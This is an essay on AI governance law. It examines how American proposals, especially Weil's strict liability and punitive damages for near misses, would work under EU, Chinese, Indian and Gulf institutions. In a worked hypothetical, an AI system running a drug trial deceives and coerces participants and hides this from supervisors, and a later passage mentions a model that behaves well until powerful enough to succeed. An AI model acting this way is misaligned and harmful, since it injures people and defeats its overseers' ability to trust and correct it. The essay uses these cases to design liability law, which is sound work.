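# American institutional assumptions in AI governance proposals, and how the proposals would work in the EU, China, India and the Gulf

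## What it means for a proposal to assume American institutions

In the early twentieth century, China imported the limited liability company from Western law. In Europe and America, this legal form let strangers pool their money in a business, since each of them could lose only what they had put in. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) reports that many Chinese firms adopted the name but still operated as unincorporated family businesses. Relatives supplied most of the capital, and kinship ties also made people honour their debts. China had imported the rule without the outside investors who made it useful in the West.

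Americans wrote many of the best-known proposals for governing frontier models, and they wrote them with American courts, agencies and companies in mind. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which US laws and bills usually define as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some proposals would make a developer pay punitive damages, require it to publish its safety plans, or license private firms to verify its models. Others would let a government order a developer to stop a model, require cloud companies to screen large training runs, track exported chips, or have rival developers agree to slow down. The EU, China, India and the Gulf states (chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia) would have to carry out all seven through different institutions.

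### Assumptions about law, agencies and markets

An institutional assumption is a court, agency, law, market or pattern of ownership that a proposal needs but does not create. For example, a bill that lets a state attorney general seek fines from a developer creates the fines but relies on an attorney general who already exists. Voters elect this official in most states, and the official does not answer to the President.

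Some assumptions concern the law itself. A proposal to make developers pay for harm relies on tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. It may also rely on punitive damages, which a court awards beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. Constitutional limits also shape proposals, though less visibly. American drafters who expect a free-speech challenge may settle for a narrower disclosure duty than they would like, and that narrowness may serve no purpose abroad.

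An American proposal may also assume a common-law system. In these systems, which the United States and India inherited from England, earlier court decisions guide or bind later ones, so judges can build up a liability rule case by case. In civil-law systems, which cover most of continental Europe, legislatures write codes and courts apply them. China's codes largely follow the civil-law model, and the Gulf states combine codes with Islamic law. A proposal that leaves the details to judges would usually need a statute in continental Europe, China or the Gulf.

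Proposals also make administrative assumptions about what an agency may do, who can overrule it, and which level of government acts. US proposals often assume that an agency will write detailed rules under a broad statute and that companies will challenge those rules in court. The threat of a lawsuit pushes the agency to gather evidence and give reasons. Under federalism, a state such as California can also regulate when Congress does not, at least until federal law overrides the state's law (preemption).

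Market assumptions are the easiest to miss, since the text of a bill rarely mentions them. Fines and damages work on a private company because its owners lose money. A checkpoint at cloud companies assumes that a few private firms own most of the compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). A licensing scheme for private auditors assumes that people with the right skills will set up auditing firms and that developers will pay them. If a government owns the laboratory, the data centre or the auditor, the same rules create different incentives.

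Applying such a proposal abroad raises three questions. Does the institution exist there? If not, is there a substitute, meaning a different local institution that could do the same job? And would the substitute preserve the incentive the proposal depends on?

State attorneys general show why the last question is separate from the others. China has no such officials, but it does have procurators, state prosecutors who can also bring civil suits on the public's behalf. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the national legislature adopted a law on this kind of public-interest litigation on 6 November 2026. But an American attorney general can win votes by suing a company that the federal government would rather leave alone, while a procurator belongs to a national hierarchy under the Communist Party's leadership and has little reason to sue a developer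 that the central government favours. A procurator is therefore an adequate substitute if the proposal needs only a public official with the power to sue, but not if that official must be independent of the national government.

The same questions apply inside the United States, where some institutions are weaker than the proposals assume. For example, many proposals call for a regulator independent of the White House. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, an annual survey by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, lists the dismissal of commissioners at the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, among the reasons to doubt federal enforcement.

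### Whether borrowed rules work

Lawyers have argued for half a century, without AI in mind, about what happens when one legal system borrows rules from another. Alan Watson, a Scottish historian of Roman law, made "legal transplants" the standard term for borrowed rules with his 1974 book *Legal Transplants*. Watson argued that borrowing is as old as law itself and a main source of legal change, and that rules move easily even between societies with little in common. He also thought that a rule changes when another society adopts it. In his view, societies can borrow the rules, concepts and institutions that people can write down, but not the spirit of the legal system they came from.

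Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer who had fled Germany for Britain, was more doubtful. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Kahn-Freund (1974) placed legal rules on a scale according to how easily they transfer between countries. Some are like a carburettor, which works in any car of the right type, and others are like a kidney, which a body may reject. He thought the most likely cause of rejection was politics, above all how a country distributes power among its organised groups. A recent British example at the time was the Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which borrowed from American labour law. British unions refused to cooperate with it, and Parliament repealed it within three years.

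In *Legal Irritants* (1998), the German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner rejected the metaphor of a legal "transplant". His example was a European directive that brought the continental idea of "good faith" into British contract law. Under the directive, a consumer contract term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Teubner argued that British law would neither absorb nor reject this clause. He thought an imported rule acts as an irritant, which disturbs the ties between law and the rest of society and sets off unplanned events. The good-faith doctrine had developed in Germany alongside close cooperation between firms, while British firms dealt with each other at arm's length, so Teubner expected the same wording to produce new differences between the two countries.

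These writers disagree partly because Watson was interested in whether a country adopts a rule, while Teubner was interested in what happens afterwards. Teubner's standard is the right one for AI safety, because a safety law that doesn't change any developer's conduct has failed, even if a parliament copied it faithfully.

Berkowitz and colleagues studied forty-nine non-socialist countries. They classed ten as "origins", which had developed their formal legal order largely from within: England, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States and the four Nordic countries in the sample. The other thirty-nine were "transplants". They counted a transplant as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as English settlers in Australia did. Eleven transplants were receptive and twenty-eight were not.

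Adaptation here requires the borrower to make an informed choice, but not necessarily to rewrite much. Japanese reformers made such a choice when they drafted a civil code on French lines, then switched to a mainly German model and left room for local custom. Colombia, by contrast, copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators deleted a requirement of state approval for new corporations, apparently without considering the effects, and later restored it when most other countries were dropping theirs.

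As their outcome the researchers built an index of "legality" from survey scores for 1980 to 1995. The scores covered the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. Their main regression, after they had dropped the variables that made no significant difference, was:

Legality = constant − 3.02 × (unreceptive transplant) − 2.06 × (French legal family) + 4.27 × (OECD member)

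Each bracket equals 1 if its description fits the country and 0 otherwise. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries. An unreceptive transplant therefore scored about three points, or 0.7 of a standard deviation, lower than an otherwise similar country. The equation leaves out receptive transplants because they could not be distinguished from origins in the data. The English, German and Scandinavian families could not be distinguished from one another either. Unreceptive transplants were also poorer, and this effect came entirely through legality. It lowered the natural logarithm of income per person by about one, which corresponds to incomes about 63 percent lower.

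How far this applies to AI rules is debatable. The study covers few countries, and China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among them. Its classifications involve judgment (the researchers themselves call it controversial to treat the United States as an origin), and only four of the twenty-eight unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD, which makes the two effects hard to separate. It also measures the reception of whole legal systems, mostly in the nineteenth century, and a single rule about AI models is a much smaller import. Still, the result is evidence against expecting an American rule to work in India just because both countries share the common law. Whether Indian officials adapt the rule, and whether Indian lawyers and companies have a use for it, probably matters more.

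### Who governs AI at the end of 2026

The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, finds no single federal AI regulator; bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice apply their general powers. The states have filled part of the gap, and the Takshashila Institution counts more than seventy AI laws in at least twenty-seven states in 2025. President Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order that threatens to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws and tells the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Colorado has since replaced its broad 2024 act with a narrower one. The courts are also strong. Federal judges can set aside an agency's rule as unlawful or arbitrary, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, they no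 longer defer to the agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Private investors and stock-market shareholders own the main developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The EU has the most complete statute. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as systems that manipulate people, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applicants. Chatbots have lighter transparency requirements, and spam filters have none. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks. Developers must document these models. The Act treats the most capable ones as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

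In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to late technical standards and national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that the high-risk duties move from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, began to apply in 2025 and were not postponed.

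The European Commission proposes such laws, and the European Parliament and the member governments adopt them. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce them. The national authorities have been slow to form, and the Takshashila Institution found that only three member states had named both kinds of authority it checked for. The Omnibus shifts enforcement work to the AI Office, which, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, has had sole authority over certain systems since 2 August 2026. Orrick identifies these as systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A company can ask the EU's courts in Luxembourg to annul a Commission decision. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, is a private French company, though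 American companies supply most of the leading models that Europeans use.

China governs AI through many separate instruments. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirms that the country still had no unified AI law on 4 November 2026. The day before, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" one. Xinhua's list of the laws that the legislature adopted on 6 November includes none on AI. For now, the main rules are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. As the Takshashila Institution points out, these apply mainly to services for the public in China and leave out research and a company's internal use, which is where a new frontier model spends its first months. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator, supported by the police and market-regulation ministries.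 A company can sue over a particular official decision, but no court can strike down a national regulation, and the courts work under Party leadership. Private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek build most of the leading models. The state matters to them as an investor and, above all, as the authority whose goodwill they need.

India has no AI statute, and its policy is still changing. The main text is the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released in November 2025. The ministry's top civil servant said at the time that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation, according to Mondaq's *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines*. The Guidelines set out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", and advise the government to rely on existing laws, amend them where gaps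 appear, and encourage voluntary measures. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's own summary, acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and places new laws in the long-term part of the action plan.

By July 2026 the same civil servant was saying that India may need a dedicated law (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). In October the minister promised a consultation paper within a month (Hindustan Times, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*). The paper is late, and the ministry blames developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, 2026, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*). Some of the advice to the government amounts to a proposal for a transplant. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) proposes that India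 borrow the EU's risk-based design while avoiding Europe's mistakes.

Indian regulators act sector by sector. The telecoms regulator, for example, issued draft guidelines on 30 October (Rai 2026, *TRAI & AI*). The Supreme Court and the state-level High Courts can strike down both statutes and government rules. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that would have let a government unit label online posts about the government as false. India's own developers are mostly private start-ups, but the state is a large supplier of their compute. According to PIB, a subsidised national pool has more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work.

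In the Gulf, rulers and their cabinets make the rules. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had passed a general AI statute by the end of 2025. Both relied on national strategies, ethics principles and data-protection laws, and on bodies close to the top of the state: Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, and the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which the king created by royal order in 2019. Saudi administrative courts can annul an agency's decision but cannot hear a challenge to what the law classes as an act of sovereignty. The UAE's two financial free zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, have their own common-law courts, where a company may find a familiar kind of judge for a commercial dispute but no way to contest national policy. Ownership differs most from the American pattern. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, the national AI company, in 2025 with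 the crown prince as its chairman, so a fine on Humain would largely move money from one public account to another. In Abu Dhabi, a government research institute builds the Falcon models, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, the largest AI company.

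## Strict liability and punitive damages for near misses

One American proposal would let people injured by an AI system collect far more than their injuries cost. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that ordinary liability falls short because most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Human extinction would leave no one alive to sue, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer long before most families received anything. A company that fears only lawsuits therefore has too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, would make the company pay earlier, when one of its systems causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster.

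### How the proposal works

The plan combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages. Weil was still defending all three in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk on them.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even if nobody proves the defendant was careless. American courts normally require the injured person to name a reasonable precaution that the defendant skipped, which is hard with frontier models because nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil compares the developer to a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. It likewise wouldn't ask whether a developer should have built a model at all. Even in product liability, a plaintiff who challenges a product's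 design usually has to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, which is hard for the same reason.

American law imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a town, which means that people who do them must pay for the resulting harm however careful they were. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat training and deploying models with unpredictable capabilities the same way.

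*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) also proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover a model nor raise enough capital to cover it alone would not be allowed to deploy it. The insurer is likely to be more cautious than the developer, and the premium is due immediately, while a lawsuit may be years away. But there is a limit to how much insurance a developer can buy. The paper assumed a ceiling of $1 trillion, but Weil later told AXRP that the ceiling was about $10 billion under current policies. He preferred to start low and raise the figure for any developer that manages to buy more cover. Ordinary damages would address risks below the ceiling, and punitive damages would address those above it.

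Weil's example of a case for punitive damages is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it fails to recruit participants honestly, the system deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. The developer presumably trusted the system enough to deploy it, so it could not have been confident that the deception would stop at one drug trial.

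In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm the system could be expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they cut the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity over all compensable harms.

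Suppose that the drug trial injures 200 volunteers, who lose $100,000 each, or $20 million in total. Suppose also that deploying the system carried a 1 in 10 chance of an incident like this one and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million. If no other compensable harm was likely, CT is a tenth of $20 million, or $2 million. The volunteers' combined loss is ten times CT, and the last fraction equals 1 because there is only one kind of harm. The punitive damages are therefore $100 million × 10, or $1 billion, which gives each volunteer $5 million in addition to the $100,000 in compensation. The developer has a 1 in 10 chance of owing these damages, so it pays $100 million on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

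This result depends on reading CT as the harm expected in advance. Weil defines it that way, but later in the same essay he suggests that a jury could add up the harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $20 million, the award would fall to $100 million, and the developer would pay only $10 million on average for a $100 million risk. His numerical example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* also makes no adjustment for the odds of the near miss. He calculates $2 billion in punitive damages from a $10 million loss and a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That amount charges the developer for the full risk only if the near miss was certain to happen.

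Under the first reading, the developer can lower its expected punitive damages only by reducing the catastrophic risk, which matters most, or by eliminating near misses altogether. Suppose it halves the chance of a bad drug trial to 1 in 20 but does nothing about the catastrophe. CT halves, the award doubles to $2 billion, and expected punitive damages stay at $100 million. If the developer halves the catastrophic risk instead, they fall to $50 million.

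The elasticities concentrate punitive damages on the revealing cases. If half of a system's expected compensable harm came from deception, with an elasticity of 1, and half from arithmetic mistakes, with an elasticity of 0.2, a dollar of harm from deception would attract five times the punitive damages of a dollar of harm from arithmetic mistakes. Someone would have to estimate these figures and N. Weil suggests that model evaluators test whether the system could take each route to catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. The sum over the tested routes would give a lower bound for N, since the evaluators may have missed some.

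### The American institutions behind the award

To collect $1 billion, the volunteers would first need a lawyer. In the United States they could hire one on contingency, paying a share of the award if they win and nothing if they lose. This lets people without savings bring an expensive lawsuit, and an award of this size would attract very good lawyers. The lawyer would then use discovery, the stage before trial when each party must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The developer's internal test results would probably be the best evidence of what it knew, and outsiders would struggle to defend a figure like 1 in 10,000 without them.

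A judge would decide, as a matter of law, whether punitive damages are available, and a jury would set the amount after hearing rival experts. Weil told AXRP that jurors need not be accurate, because developers will still expect to pay roughly the right sum if awards are too high about as often as they are too low.

For damages to deter, the defendant must also be able to pay and care about the loss. A $1 billion award would barely affect Google, but it could bankrupt a start-up, whose owners would lose only what they had invested. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the prospect of damages is unlikely to sway government officials, who respond more to political incentives than to economic ones.

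### Whether American courts would award it

The volunteers' $1 billion is fifty times their loss, and the US Constitution probably rules out such a ratio. In the leading case, *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had treated a customer badly after a car accident. Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the punitive award. The justices set no maximum but wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary treatment by the state. They added that the limit may be one to one when the compensation is substantial.

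At a ratio of nine to one, the volunteers would receive $180 million in punitive damages. The developer's expected payment would be $18 million, less than a fifth of the catastrophic risk. A ratio of one to one is more likely when compensation is $20 million, and the expected payment would then be $2 million. Recent awards against technology companies are in this lower range. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that a California jury awarded a woman $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages for the harm that social media did to her as a child.

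The reasoning in *State Farm* is as much a problem for Weil's proposal as the ratio. The Utah court had defended its award partly by arguing that the insurer would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases, so the rare punishment had to be large. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm the customers suffered. Weil similarly argues that a large award in a near miss would make up for harm that will never reach a court.

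Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), in which a smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The majority held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. The jury may consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff. In an AI catastrophe, almost all the victims would be outside the lawsuit. The 200 volunteers could argue that a global disaster would have hurt them too, but their share of the harm would be tiny. These limits are not completely rigid, since the Oregon courts later upheld the widow's award again on other grounds and the Supreme Court let it stand.

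Most states also reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and a developer that followed the industry's normal safety practices would rarely have shown either. Weil thinks this requirement is a mistake if the purpose is deterrence. He draws on the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. Courts did not take their advice, and Weil told AXRP that nobody should expect them to take his. He has more hope for legislatures, which could abolish the malice requirement by statute. The statute would warn developers in advance, which might meet the Supreme Court's demand for fair notice. It wouldn't resolve the Court's other concerns, because the award could still be out of proportion to the volunteers' injuries and would still punish the developer for endangering people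 who aren't plaintiffs.

So far legislators have taken up only the first part of the plan. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". The bill applies only if the AI system behaved in a way that would count as negligent, wrongful or criminal in a human adult, and if neither the user nor a company that modified the system is to blame. A developer is not liable if the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or if it merely performed worse than the user expected. The bill resembles the rule that holds employers liable for their employees' conduct, and the drug-trial volunteers would have a good claim under it. But it contains no punitive damages or insurance requirement. Weil endorsed the 2025 version, which the Rhode Island General Assembly described as closing a loophole for people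 harmed by AI systems they never used.

In March 2026 a committee held the bill for further study, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Gilrein (2026) had opposed it on behalf of TechNet, a technology industry group, arguing that it would make Rhode Island an outlier and remove the incentive to invest in safety, since a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. But care prevents accidents, and a strictly liable developer that avoids an accident also avoids paying damages, whether or not a court would have found it negligent.

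The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* announced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products, which state courts have answered inconsistently, but product liability alone falls well short of making AI companies pay for catastrophes.

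### Whether tort law should lead or fill gaps

Weil wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance, with regulation in a supporting role. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) favour the reverse, and would choose regulation if they had to pick one. They still value tort law because it already applies, adapts to each case, and is harder for an industry to capture than a single agency. They also think it would strengthen regulation, since courts treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence.

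One of their reasons is that damages cannot deter a company from causing harm greater than its total worth. Another is that a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved in, say, the theft of a bank password. Most claims settle before judgment, so precedents accumulate slowly. The threat of liability can also discourage a company from investigating its own models, because the records might help a future plaintiff. Its deterrent effect depends on the company's own estimate of the risk, so the developers that most underestimate the danger will be the least cautious.

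Weil answers several of these points. Near-miss punitive damages are meant for harms that exceed a company's worth, and an insurer's judgment can correct a reckless developer's. On expertise, he argues that regulators would need the same estimates of catastrophic risk as juries, but earlier and with less evidence, because no system would have failed yet. He also thinks strict liability encourages developers to invent new precautions, because they must pay for all their accidents. He thinks negligence law and regulation do this less well, since they reward developers for adopting precautions that are already known.

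They disagree partly about whether regulators know enough to write safety rules. If Weil is right that nobody can write rules that would make a frontier model safe, it makes sense to put the cost on the companies best placed to find out how. If regulators can already identify useful precautions, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, requiring them is quicker than waiting for someone to be hurt. As of late 2026, governments and developers have written quite a few such rules, though nobody can show that they are sufficient.

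They also depend on different views of how AI disasters happen. Weil's method needs what he calls warning shots, small harms that share a cause with the large ones. He acknowledges that developers who expect few warning shots have little to fear from the formula. This is a serious limit, because one much-discussed danger is a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed, and such a model might produce no near misses.

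The two positions are also closer than they seem, because both call for legislation. Weil wants liability to be established by statute because, he says, courts are too slow and too unlikely to act. A civil-law parliament could, at least in form, pass the same kind of statute that Congress or a state would have to pass.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout accepts Weil's aim but would not rely on lawsuits to achieve it. He argues that punitive damages for near misses would need an unprecedented change in doctrine, that suitable cases may be hard to find, that juries' estimates would be erratic, and that companies might respond by hiring better lawyers. He would have the government insure catastrophic risks and charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run. A regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would set the fee. To encourage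 honesty, the survey would pay respondents for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Even with these payments, developers would be tempted to understate their own risks, so Trout suggests either raising the payments sharply or ignoring a developer's estimate when the government calculates that developer's fee. A developer could still lower its fee by reducing the risks the survey covers.

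The fee does not require a near miss, and almost any country with a competent tax office could collect it. But it needs experts who can say that a national champion is dangerous without damaging their careers, which is easier in the EU than in China or Saudi Arabia.

Private insurance is a poor replacement for either scheme. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. A law that requires insurance will also have little effect in a country where damages are low, because insurers charge for what their clients may have to pay. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could raise the cost of insurance so much that it hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

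### The European Union

If the drug trial took place in Europe, the volunteers would have a better claim to their $20 million than in most American states, and almost no claim to the $1 billion. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. It counts software, including cloud-based AI systems, as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. American courts are still deciding both points. Member states must have the directive in national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so older models remain under a 1985 directive that did not mention software.

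The volunteers would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. Chambers' *Defective by Design* calls the new right to evidence the directive's most significant innovation. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant documents. This is narrower than American discovery, because a European judge must find the request necessary and proportionate, but if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. In a case about a model that nobody fully understands, they could still help the claimant more than disclosed documents would.

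Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed the system's tendency to deceive. Weil's strict liability has no such exception, and its purpose is to make developers pay for dangers that current science can't detect, so that they improve the science.

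Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it does not cover purely financial loss. If the system had emptied 200 companies' bank accounts instead of injuring 200 people, the companies would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier by presuming that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

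Most of continental Europe has no tradition of punitive damages. Courts there use private law to restore the victim's position and leave punishment to the state. Professional judges set the amount, the losing party normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, and several countries restrict contingency fees. Consumer associations can bring claims for a group, which partly fills the role of entrepreneurial lawyers in the US. The directive forbids member states from passing stricter rules on matters within its scope, but it allows liability on other grounds and mentions national laws that make operators strictly liable for genetically modified organisms. A member state could perhaps pass a similar law for frontier models.

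Europe's substitute for a punitive award is a regulator's fine. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $30 billion in turnover could face a fine of $900 million, close to the volunteers' hypothetical award. But the Commission has to show that the developer broke a rule intentionally or negligently. A developer that followed every rule and still came close to disaster would not be fined, though it would still owe the volunteers $20 million.

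### China

Chinese law allows punitive damages in more situations than most European law does, but in many of them it sets the amount by formula. Under the Civil Code, producers are strictly liable for defective products. If a producer knowingly sells a defective product that causes death or serious injury, the victim may also claim punitive damages, which the consumer protection law caps at twice the loss. For fraud, the consumer protection law sets damages at three times the price the consumer paid, with a minimum of 500 yuan (about $70), which does little to deter a company whose chatbot is free.

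With punitive damages of twice their loss, the volunteers could receive $40 million on top of their compensation. This is more than they would get from an American court that applied a one-to-one limit, but only a twenty-fifth of what the formula requires. As under the American rule, the award depends on the company's state of mind.

The volunteers' claims might fail before a court considers the multiples. In a case that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, heard a claim by a man who had asked a chatbot about a university. The chatbot gave him false information and, when he challenged it, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company. More importantly for other victims, it classified generative AI as a service rather than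 a product, so the claimant had to prove fault. The developer had warned users about errors and taken standard measures to reduce them, which the court found sufficient.

Chinese courts don't follow precedent as American courts do, and the case involved no physical injury, so a court might reach a different result for an AI system that runs drug trials. Still, the judgment's approach conflicts with Weil's proposal, because a developer that takes the usual precautions isn't liable and the user bears the remaining risk.

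Most of the other features of American litigation are missing. Lay assessors sit with the judges in some trials, but no American-style jury sets damages. Claimants have no broad right to the other party's documents. Lawyers may work for a contingency fee in some civil cases, but not in group lawsuits, where it would matter most.

When a harm is large enough to become political, the Chinese government tends to handle compensation outside the courts. In 2008 milk powder containing the chemical melamine made about 300,000 Chinese infants ill and killed at least six. Courts declined to accept many of the families' lawsuits. The authorities instead organised a fund of about 1.1 billion yuan from 22 dairy companies, which paid 200,000 yuan for a death and 2,000 yuan for a milder illness. Deterrence came from criminal courts, which sentenced the chairwoman of the largest company involved to life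 in prison, and the state executed two men who had made or sold the contaminated ingredients.

An AI executive in China may fear prosecutors and Party officials more than an American executive fears a jury. But those officials react to harm that has already become a scandal. They can substitute for a jury in punishing a disaster, but not in imposing the damages Weil wanted to add for near misses.

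### India

India has the legal doctrine closest to Weil's. In December 1985 a factory in Delhi leaked oleum, a form of sulphuric acid that gives off a toxic gas. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court used the case to create "absolute liability". A business that engages in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity must pay for any resulting accident, without the defences that English law allows, such as sabotage by a stranger or an act of God. The court added that larger and wealthier businesses should pay more, so that compensation acts as a deterrent.

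So Indian judges have already taken two steps that Weil thinks American judges will refuse to take. They impose liability without fault on dangerous activities, and they have approved damages above the ordinary level without requiring malice. They base those damages on the company's capacity to pay rather than the risk it created, so Google would owe more than a start-up for the same near miss. But an Indian court could change that measure without having to overcome a precedent like *State Farm*. The volunteers would find it harder to persuade the court that deploying an AI model is inherently dangerous, because the precedents concern chemicals and gas.

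The judges had in mind a larger accident at Bhopal, where a pesticide plant leaked methyl isocyanate over the city on the night of 2 December 1984. Thousands of people died, and the authorities eventually compensated more than half a million for injuries. The plant belonged to an Indian company in which Union Carbide, an American corporation, held just over half the shares. The Indian government took over the victims' claims by statute and sued Union Carbide in New York.

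The Indian government sued Union Carbide in the United States over the Bhopal gas leak because it wanted American discovery, an American jury and access to the parent company's assets. Its lawyers argued that Indian courts were not equipped for such a case, while Union Carbide's lawyers praised them. In 1986 the federal judge, John Keenan, ruled that India was the more suitable place to hear the suit and dismissed it. Nearly three years later, with the case still unfinished, India's Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million, although the government had asked for more than $3 billion. The settlement averaged less than $1,000 for each person who eventually received compensation. In 2023, the court rejected the government's last attempt to obtain more.

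Union Carbide settled after *Mehta* but before trial, so the case never tested the new doctrine. The settlement reflected what the company would agree to and included nothing extra for deterrence. If the volunteers' claim ended the same way, the developer would pay a fraction of their $20 million, many years late.

Delay remains the main obstacle, because India's courts have more than 50 million pending cases. Indian bar rules also forbid contingency fees, and no jury would hear the claim. Consumer tribunals are meant to be faster, and a 2019 statute lets them award punitive damages, but volunteers in a drug trial may not count as consumers.

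India's higher courts have also been cautious about awarding punitive damages. In 1997 a fire at the Uphaar cinema in Delhi killed 59 people. The Delhi High Court awarded the victims' families 25 million rupees in punitive damages, and in 2011 the Supreme Court cut this to 2.5 million, then worth about $50,000. Indian case law would frighten a developer who read nothing else, but payments this small would not change its plans.

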